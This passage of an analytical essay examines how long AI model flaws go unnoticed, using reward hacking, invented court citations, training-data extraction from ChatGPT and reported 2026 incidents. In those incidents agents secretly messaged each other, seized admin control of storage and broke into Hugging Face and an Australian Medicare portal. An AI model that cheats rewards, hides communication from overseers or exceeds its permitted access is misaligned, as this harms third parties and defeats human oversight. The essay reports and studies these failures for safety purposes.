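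The usual safety training only partly fixed this. Afterwards the model behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but most of the other bad behavior did not develop. A plausible reason is that cheating with permission doesn't teach the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

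The researchers taught the model how to cheat before training began, and they chose tasks where cheating would work. The experiment therefore shows what reward hacking in realistic training can lead to, but gives little idea of how often this has happened in released models. Still, it weakens the case for treating reward hacking as just a nuisance in test results.

### Why known flaws stay in service

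The obvious fix for reward hacking is to have another model look for cheating during training and lower the score when it finds any. METR warned in 2025 that this also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs, 80 crudely and 20 subtly, and the monitor catches only the crude cases. Training against the monitor could eliminate the crude cheating, and the measured rate would fall to zero while the subtle cheating remained or became more common. METR thought it safer to use the monitor to find the loopholes and then close them in the scoring program. This is slower because someone has to fix each task separately, and a new task may have a loophole nobody has seen.

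Hallucination can also persist because graders miss it. Some benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the correct one, and Kalai and colleagues note that such a grader sometimes accepts a confident wrong answer. The model being tested then gets a good score for the behavior its developer is trying to remove.

In other cases the developer decides against a repair because of its known drawbacks. A model that admits ignorance more often will answer fewer questions, and one that checks every fact will be slower and more expensive. The Luna update did the reverse, giving up some accuracy for a better tone. A developer that waited to fix every known flaw would never release a model, so it has to choose which flaws to tolerate and at what rate.

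Customers make a similar choice. Suppose a firm saves $5 every time a model answers a question in place of an employee, and a false answer costs the firm $40. The firm saves money overall as long as fewer than one answer in eight is false. At an error rate of 3%, it saves an average of $3.80 per answer, so it has no reason to stop using the model and little reason to press the provider for a better one.

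That calculation leaves out the costs to anyone else who relies on the answer. If each false answer costs $400 in total, and customers or members of the public bear $360 of it, the average answer loses $7 overall while the firm still gains $3.80. A known flaw can therefore persist for a long time when it harms people other than those who could withdraw the model.

False citations in court filings are a well-documented example. In March 2023, lawyers representing Roberto Mata in a suit against the airline Avianca filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find several of the cases. In June, the judge fined Mata's lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge they had falsely named as the author of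 an opinion.

The flaw was common knowledge by then, but an opponent found these instances only because it had a strong motive to check the brief. Most people who receive a false answer have no such opponent. Avianca had to pay lawyers to search for cases that didn't exist, and the court spent months on the matter, although neither had chosen to use ChatGPT.

The publicity did not stop such filings. By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI. His database can't include false citations that neither the other side nor the judge looked up.

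## How long do flaws last when users cannot see them?

Some flaws stay hidden from outsiders because they appear only after requests that ordinary users never make, or in tests and training runs that the public never sees. Other flaws are easier to catch. An opposing lawyer can look up a doubtful citation, and users' complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days.

### Memorized text in ChatGPT

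Language models memorize part of their training text, some of which is private. Developers try to train chat models not to recite it, and ChatGPT hardly ever did on the usual tests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT recite training text about 150 times as often. The prompt yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200. Of the outputs checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized details such as email addresses or phone numbers.

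| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 1, 2023 | OpenAI offers gpt-3.5-turbo, the version the researchers tested, to developers |
| July 11 | Milad Nasr notices strange output while working on a different paper |
| July 31 | The team matches the output with a public dataset and realizes what it is |
| August 30 | The team tells OpenAI |
| November 28 | The team publishes, after the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for a repair |

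OpenAI therefore heard about the flaw nine months after ChatGPT's release and six months after gpt-3.5-turbo became available to developers. The better estimate of the discovery lag depends on whether earlier versions also had the flaw, which the researchers did not test. They had found the strange output 50 days before they told OpenAI, and spent 20 days working out what it was and 30 preparing a draft to send.

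The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* estimated that people had probably spent more than a billion hours with the chatbot. As far as the researchers could tell, none of those people had noticed how readily it could recite its training data. The researchers attributed this to the training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant, which hid the memorization without removing it. A standard test for memorization gives a model the beginning of a known passage and checks whether it continues word for word. The researchers ran this test with 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already recited and had therefore memorized. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them, while a related model with less training for conversation completed 75%.

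The standard test made ChatGPT look unusually private, but it was the least private model the team studied. The researchers thought the flaw should have been found earlier, and they recommended testing the underlying model as well as the finished assistant. Their criticism is fair to OpenAI, though not to users, who had no reason to try such a prompt. OpenAI had the underlying model, and the result for the sibling model suggests that an ordinary test of the underlying model would have produced clear signs of the flaw.

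Several other researchers noticed the same odd behavior in early August 2023 but did not realize that the text came from the training data. Memorized text looks like any other text until someone finds the original. Nasr and colleagues automatically compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from the web, but this missed many matches. Of 494 outputs they also searched for by hand, the automatic comparison had matched 70, while the manual search found 150 on the internet.

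It is hard to say when a flaw like this has been removed. A developer can quickly block a particular prompt, but the memorized text stays in the weights, and another prompt may bring it out. The team compared such flaws to security holes that lie dormant in software, sometimes for decades.

### Ten weeks of messages between agents

The hidden flaws that caused the most alarm in 2026 involved agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. In July, agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part and ran without its usual safeguards.

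According to the technical report that OpenAI published with its summary, the trouble had begun two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note asking for the file in a storage system that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported these events after OpenAI's executives first described them at a security conference in August.

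OpenAI's staff came across parts of the problem three times before they connected it with Hugging Face:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and also saw some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could go on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this decision its main point.
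- On July 5, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the storage system, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the system down, closed the routes it knew of and resumed the tests on July 7. The repair happened to erase the messages, but agents had a new message board by July 8.

The first sign therefore came two weeks after the first message, and recognition came on July 20, almost ten weeks after that message. OpenAI treated the July 5 incident as a security hole to close, though one could argue for dating recognition to then, since it certainly knew by that date that its agents had compromised one of its systems. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board or its significance, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. The company had most of the facts, but in separate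 places. Like blocking a single prompt in ChatGPT, its repair also left the agents just as ready to look for another route.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from July 11, the entry date in OpenAI's report, to July 13. Fortune dates the entry to July 9. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own investigation recovered traces of the agents from July 9, which probably explains Fortune's date. It also reports that Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.

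The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found some Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026).

The victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though the activity was large. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* reports that 1,206 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and that more than 700 took part in the attack. Without the victim's evidence, OpenAI might have needed longer to find out what its agents had done outside the company.

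Outsiders have checked only part of this history. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a colleague from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their work covered June 26 to July 13, so the account of what OpenAI's staff saw in May comes only from OpenAI.

The delay also gave the behavior time to grow. When OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that two kinds of misconduct had become more frequent as training went on: probing the surrounding computer system for ways to cheat, and forbidden communication between agents. Training had reinforced the cheating. An unnoticed flaw can get worse every day during training, while in a finished product it usually stays the same until the next update.

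### Six incidents and their dates

Other cases became known in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The table uses American dates except where an Australian agency or minister acted.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer detected it | Notice to those affected | Made public | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | From May 12 | Partly around May 26; fully in July | No outside party at first | August 5 | An OpenAI team |
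| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | OpenAI |
| Claude models in three companies' systems | From April | By July 30 | Unclear | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Gemini models in three companies' systems | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear |
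| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Unclear | Late September | OpenAI's monitoring |

The dates for OpenAI's cases come from its own reports or government documents, while those for the other two developers have weaker sources. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure and dated the tests back to April. Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies, but the May date comes from a passing mention in *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, an article by the Russian news site The Insider. The article adds that Meta had also admitted an intrusion by one of its models.

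No outside researcher was the first to notice a flaw in any case where the first observer is known. This is unsurprising, since outsiders could experiment with ChatGPT but had no access to the developers' internal runs.

All six incidents took place during training or testing, and several involved models that the public never used. They show how long developers can miss behavior in their own records, but they don't measure how long a public product stayed flawed. The lags in public products could be shorter. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had switched them off for the test to measure the model's full ability. The lags could also be longer, because privacy rules limit what staff may read of customers' conversations, as Anthropic found in 2025, and internal tests have no such limit. The memorized text is the only case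 in which a flaw was definitely in a mass-market product, and it went undiscovered for at least six months.

The September 20 case had by far the shortest lag. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that an employee acknowledged the alert three minutes after it arrived. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI found the misconduct within minutes because it was by then monitoring for it in real time, and most of the exposure came after the discovery.

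### The Medicare portal

The delay in the Australian case is the best publicly documented of these, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in November 2026. OpenAI had given an agent a research question about public spending on medicines. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. When the portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, blocked its access to some of the data, the agent found a way in and opened files that were not public.

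Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from those documents. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, eastern Australian time, which was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, and the company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, Australian time. The delay between the breach and the email was 83 days in either country's time. Newspapers and the government have generally given it as 84, which counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

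For the first month of those 83 days, nobody was looking. OpenAI began to review its older runs only after it learned of its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 20. The review found the Medicare case within about three weeks. OpenAI then knew about the case for at least four weeks before it told the agency.

OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can report security problems, and staff there first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced the breach on September 24. He criticized OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had detected nothing, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

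Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but the Australian government never detected the one in its Medicare portal. The difference is probably due to scale, since a smaller breach can be harder to notice. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and ran programs on dozens of its servers. The Medicare portal had a single intruder, which stayed for about an hour and left only a small trace.

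This incident seems to have been minor. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". If it had been serious, the agency would still have gone 83 days before it could begin to protect anyone. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had learned to inform people early, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately.

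### Searching old logs

Developers keep logs of what their agents do, so the evidence for most of these incidents existed from the first day. Some of it was in plain English, and a reader would have needed no special skill to see the problem. While agents that had broken into Hugging Face's servers were waiting to copy out a dataset, one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

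There are too many runs for people to read. The Australian documents refer to "billions" of runs in OpenAI's review. At one minute per run, reading one billion would take about 8,300 people a full working year. A developer must therefore use software to read them, usually another language model given a description of what to look for.

Searching past records is a good way to find more cases of a known behavior. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face incident to improve its monitor's detection of that kind of behavior, then searched the training records again and found the rise in misconduct. Without that hindsight, the monitor would presumably have caught less in May. Misconduct that nobody has yet thought to describe can remain undetected in the logs even after many searches.

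The first result of a search may also be wrong or incomplete. In its email of September 10, OpenAI told the Australian agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords or keys for other systems). By the end of the month, OpenAI had said publicly that the agent retrieved credentials, in a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Marles had described the agents' activity on three other Australian websites as entirely normal and limited to public information, but OpenAI later said that one state system had returned internal settings and logs, and that it was unclear whether another should have been open to the agents at all.

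Anthropic's search was smaller and better defined. Tom's Hardware reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude had internet access and found three, about one in 47,000, in which Claude had broken into a real company. Anthropic regards these cases mainly as its own operational failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, so they may have taken the real companies for part of the exercise. On that reading, the hidden fault was more in the test than in Claude's behavior, and it lasted up to about three months.

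OpenAI's review also found harm to its own customers. In 53 instances, agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but few can have expected this, and they had no way of knowing that an agent in a training run was handling their pictures.

The total number of such episodes is unknown. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something evaluators would consider problematic. The count comes from unnamed sources and includes both successful and failed attempts, as well as tests in which the companies deliberately tried to provoke misbehavior. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

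The count is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. Mills's sources spoke of hundreds of thousands of test runs or more at each company, while OpenAI's own review covered billions. Thirty thousand episodes would be 5% of 600,000 runs but only 0.003% of a billion. Deliberate tests can add to such a total quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with its test environment in 1.5% of runs in two evaluations, at least some of which set tasks that it could not solve any other way. At that rate, 100,000 runs of tests designed to provoke this behavior would produce 1,500 episodes.

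Someone has to sort through the episodes to find the ones that aren't trivial, even if most are. Sam Altman conceded in September that OpenAI's review had been slower than the company wanted. By October, the company was reviewing agent tests from as far back as November 2025, so an incident from that month would already have gone undiscovered for eleven months.

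## How does the rarity of a flaw affect the time to find it?

A rare flaw can escape notice because nobody has looked at enough responses. Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed 141,006 test runs of Claude. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have missed all three about 98% of the time. Once a model is in public use, it produces an enormous number of responses, and the time to discovery then also depends on how often people who encounter the flaw recognize and report it.

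### A model with three quantities

Suppose a flaw appears in a fraction p of a model's responses, and the model gives r responses a day. Each occurrence has a probability d of leading to a useful report, meaning that somebody recognizes the flaw and tells the developer in a form it can act on. Each response then produces a useful report with probability pd, so the first one takes 1/(pd) responses on average. At r responses a day, that is

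mean wait = 1/(prd) days

Suppose a model gives r responses per day, a fraction p of them contain the flaw, and each occurrence has probability d of leading to a useful report. The first useful report then comes after an average of 1/d occurrences. If the developer recognizes the flaw from that report and takes T days to remove it, the flaw occurs another prT times. The expected total is therefore 1/d + prT occurrences.

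Suppose a flaw appears in one of every million responses, and the model gives a billion responses a day. The flaw then occurs 1,000 times a day. If one in 10,000 occurrences leads to a useful report, the first such report takes 10 days on average, after 10,000 occurrences. Taking three days to respond to the report adds 3,000 more.

If use of the model doubles, the mean wait falls to five days, but the flaw still occurs 10,000 times before anyone usefully reports it. It then occurs another 6,000 times while the developer responds, instead of 3,000, because it appears twice as often and the developer works no faster. Greater use therefore leads to earlier discovery but raises total occurrences from 13,000 to 16,000.

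The actual wait can be much shorter or longer than the mean. The probability that no useful report has arrived after t days is about e^(−prdt). In the example with a billion responses a day, half of such flaws would produce a useful report within seven days, but one in 20 would take more than 30.

Rarity affects how long a flaw lasts, but not how many times it occurs before discovery. That number is 1/d, which doesn't contain p and depends on how easy the flaw is to recognize and report. The table shows three invented flaws in a model that gives a billion responses a day.

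| Flaw | p | d | Mean wait | Occurrences by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 10 days | 10,000 |
| Extremely rare but obvious | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 10 days | 10 |
| Common but hard to see | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 100 days | 1 billion |

Discovering a flaw only after it has occurred ten times does little harm if the flaw is an odd turn of phrase, but it is terrible if the flaw can kill somebody. That is the main reason to look for rare flaws before release.

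### What a clean test proves

A test of 100,000 responses will miss a flaw that occurs in one of every million responses with probability (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. If the test finds nothing, the developer can still put an upper limit on the flaw's rate, p. By the rule of three, after n responses with no occurrence, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from zero to about 3/n. The upper limit is the value of p at which the test would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

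After 100,000 clean responses, the developer can claim only that the flaw affects fewer than about three responses in 100,000. At a billion responses a day, the flaw could still occur 30,000 times daily. To claim a rate below one in a million, the developer would need three million clean responses, or six million if its grader catches only half of the occurrences.

Those totals are much larger than the few thousand tasks that can reveal a three-point drop in average quality. OpenAI's replay of real conversations also has difficulty finding rare flaws. The lowest rate it can detect is one case in 200,000 messages, and a flaw just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

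*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. This is hard to dispute near one in a billion, where a developer would need three billion clean responses from each new version to be confident that the probability is lower. But it seems too pessimistic near one in 100,000, at least for a large company, because 300,000 responses would be enough.

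### Forecasting failures that a test did not contain

A developer can learn more from a small test by asking each question many times. Language models generate text partly at random, so a request that a model refuses 99 times may succeed on the hundredth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the share of answers to it that show a given behavior. Ordinary tests record only whether one answer to each query was bad, while the elicitation probability shows how likely the query is to produce a bad answer.

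Most of the danger often lies in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain worse queries than a small test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C / n^b

where C and b are positive constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

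Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1.8%. For these two probabilities, −ln Q is about 8 and 4, so it halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending the line gives predicted values of 2 for one query in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, or elicitation probabilities of 14% and 37%. Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would most likely not have produced the bad behavior, but a deployment with 100,000 queries should include one that produces it more than a third of the time.

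In the main experiments, the researchers tried to get four models to give instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of each from before assistant training. For each substance, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with results on up to 90,000 others. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the instructions, or a keyword from that sentence.

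They also forecast how many system prompts would make a model choose a misaligned option when none in the small test had done so. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different trades and personalities, and the model under test answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table compares their average errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test results instead of a line to the worst ones. An error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

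| What they forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that produce a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

Forecasts for the worst query came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even a large relative error was small in absolute terms. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time,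 compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence.

In a smaller experiment, researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The experiments also showed that a deployment can be very likely to produce a harmful answer even when no single query is likely to elicit one, because many small chances add up.

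The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use, and it only works for a behavior that somebody has already defined. No forecast covered a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to millions or billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and in one application their overestimates grew as the forecasts got longer. I would trust the method more when it predicts that a flaw will appear than when it predicts that one won't.

 

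A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence because it comes from a line fitted to old queries, which doesn't reflect how attackers will adapt their queries or what new uses ordinary users will find.

Later work has mostly refined the same idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a forecast based on 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries closely matched the risk in the other 70%, though the forecast extrapolated by little more than a factor of two. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast from a few tasks. An alternative to forecasting is to search directly for prompts that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong prompts.

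### What older software teaches

Software engineers did much of this arithmetic decades ago. In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM published data on the faults customers had encountered in nine of the company's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduce his figures in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*. The table groups the faults by how long a typical customer would use the software before encountering a given one.

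| Mean time to meet the fault | Share of faults | Share of the failures customers see |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 to 5,000 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 to 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 to 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 to 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

About a third of the faults were in the rarest class, which a single installation would meet about once in 5,000 years. IBM heard about them only because it had so many customers. Among 10,000 installations, somebody will meet such a fault about twice a year. The nine products had very similar distributions of faults. Nobody has published comparable data for language models, but if they resemble these products, a few common flaws cause most of the trouble and are found early, and many rare ones are found later.

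Rarity was a good reason not to worry about most of those IBM faults, but it isn't one when a single failure is a disaster. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft control software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. They used the same formula for the chance of a failure in n trials. Observing one failure at that rate would take about ten billion hours of testing, which is 1.14 million years on one machine or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

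Testing would take too long even if testers repaired bugs as they found them. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing the first few bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. But if the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

They were equally doubtful about running several versions of a program and taking the majority result. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The same caution applies when one language model checks another, particularly if they were trained on similar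 text.

A chatbot that gives a billion responses a day accumulates operating experience far faster than any aircraft computer. Its users carry out the enormous test that Butler and Finelli considered infeasible. This helps find flaws that people recognize, but the users also suffer the failures.

The benefits of testing diminish as it goes on. A bug that causes a fraction E of tests to fail survives t tests with probability e^(−Et), which falls quickly. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain why the failure rate of a large program falls much more slowly, roughly as k/t for some constant k. After t tests, most bugs with rates well above 1/t are gone, and those with much lower rates remain but cause few failures. The remaining failures therefore come mainly from bugs with rates around 1/t, and a large program has some bugs at every rate.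 If a program fails once in 1,000 tests after 100,000 tests of debugging, reaching one failure in 10,000 will take about a million tests in total.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a worst-case limit that is easy to adapt to language models. A flaw with rate p is still undiscovered after n responses with probability e^(−pdn), so it contributes p × e^(−pdn) to the expected failure rate. That product is largest when p = 1/(dn), where it equals 1/(edn), with e about 2.718. For N flaws, then,

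remaining failure rate ≤ N/(edn)

If there are 100 flaws, d has its earlier value, and the model has given a billion responses a day for a month, the limit is about 12 flawed responses per million, or 12,000 a day. The real figure would probably be lower, because the limit is reached only if all 100 flaws have the most troublesome rate.

It also assumes that the developer fixes each flaw immediately and that the pattern of use stays the same. When people start using the model in a new area, experience from other areas is of little use. Training can also change behavior anywhere, so a year of experience with an old version may reveal little about the rare flaws of a newly trained one. Repairs can also add flaws. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures he studied to earlier attempts to fix something else.

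### When the assumptions fail

One report is seldom enough, because developers receive many complaints about things that are not faults and may wait for several that agree. If recognition takes m useful reports, the mean wait becomes m/(prd), and the mean number of occurrences before discovery becomes m/d. If 20 reports were needed, the flaw in the first example would last 200 days and occur 200,000 times, on average, before recognition. A strange symptom, like Thai characters in an English answer, may need only two or three reports, whereas a vague impression that the model has become less clever may need hundreds.

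Occurrences also cluster, which can lengthen or shorten the delay depending on whether repetition makes the flaw easier to recognize. Suppose the 1,000 daily occurrences fall on ten customers, with 100 each. If each customer treats its 100 occurrences as one event and has a one-in-10,000 chance of reporting it that day, the developer gets a useful report once every 1,000 days on average. But people who see the same mistake 100 times a day are more likely to notice a pattern. If each customer has a one-in-20 chance of reporting it on a given day, the developer gets a report every two days on average.

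How a flaw is spread across requests also affects testing. A rate of one in a million may mean that every request has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the flaw, in which case asking 1,000 different questions 1,000 times each has a 63% chance of producing it. Or it may mean that the model always fails on one kind of request that makes up a millionth of its traffic. The same test then has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw, because repeating a question doesn't test any new kinds of request.

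Some flaws need a trigger that no test contains. ChatGPT recited its training data in response to a prompt that nobody had reason to write, and the bug that made Claude Code forgetful appeared only after an hour's pause. For such flaws, p is zero in the test however long it runs, so the rule of three sets no limit on p in real use. Triggers also change after release. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) followed a large IBM operating system for two years and found that the mix of events that turned dormant faults into failures shifted over that period. A language model's flaw could likewise go from very rare to constant when a popular product starts sending the request that triggers it.

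The model is most sensitive to d, the quantity developers know least about. *Good enough reliability models*, a post on a software engineering blog, lists three conditions for a user to experience a fault: the mistake must exist, an input must trigger it, and its effect must become visible. A false but plausible date in a summary meets the first two conditions but often not the third. As d approaches zero, the expected wait grows without limit, and adding users only increases exposure to the flaw.

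The value of d also depends on p, because people check a model's work less when it is usually right. Making a flaw rarer can therefore make each occurrence less likely to be caught. If p and d in the first example both fell to a tenth of their values, the mean wait would rise from 10 days to 1,000. On average, the flaw would occur 100,000 times before the first useful report, up from 10,000.

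## How fast do new models enter products and workplaces?

Heavier use of a model brings useful reports of its flaws sooner, but it also exposes more people to each flaw in the meantime. How quickly a new model comes into heavy use depends on who has to act. When OpenAI changes the default model in ChatGPT, existing users get the new one within hours or days without doing anything. Developers who build models into their products have to change their own software, which can take weeks or months. Firms and people who have never used AI need a reason to start, and this kind of adoption has been going on for years.

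### New models for existing users

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and opened it to developers the next day, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026). In early May, a lighter version, GPT-5.5 Instant, became ChatGPT's default. Paying subscribers could keep the previous default, GPT-5.3, for three more months, Quartz (2026) reported, but free users could not, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*.

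The change also affected conversations that people had already started. OpenAI warns on a help page that these now run on GPT-5.5 and that the answers may differ when a user continues one. Corporate customers also moved automatically. Those whose work relies on an older model can turn some older models back on for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

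Later in May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant without renaming it, to make its answers easier to read, with fewer long bullet lists, and removed a side panel for editing text and code (The Decoder, 2026). Someone who used the free version of ChatGPT throughout April and May would have had at least three versions of the default model without changing any settings.

### When integrators switch

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can adopt a new one just as fast. If they request the model called "chat-latest", they get OpenAI's new default without editing their code. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalog of common faults in software built on language models, lists this practice as a fault and recommends pinned versions instead.

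The best public evidence on when integrators switch models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can call hundreds of models through one interface. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it in *State of AI* (2025). Several new open models reached heavy use within weeks of release and remained heavily used after the launch. The researchers take this as a sign that developers had put them into real products.

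The study has a bias, since all its authors work for OpenRouter or for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They have chosen a service designed to make switching between models easy, many are developers, and more than half of the recent traffic was programming. A bank or a hospital probably adopts new models more slowly.

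Even on OpenRouter, some users keep using the same model for months. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, while people who started later left sooner. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the early users had found the first model able to do a particular job and then built their systems around it. That is plausible, but the records don't include the text of the conversations and can't show why users stayed.

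Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They report that the ten leading models of December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier and did not exist ten months earlier. More than half of the firms in their data use a single model in any given month, and most of the others give one model over 90% of their use. When a firm that relies on one model switches, almost all its AI use moves to the new model at once.

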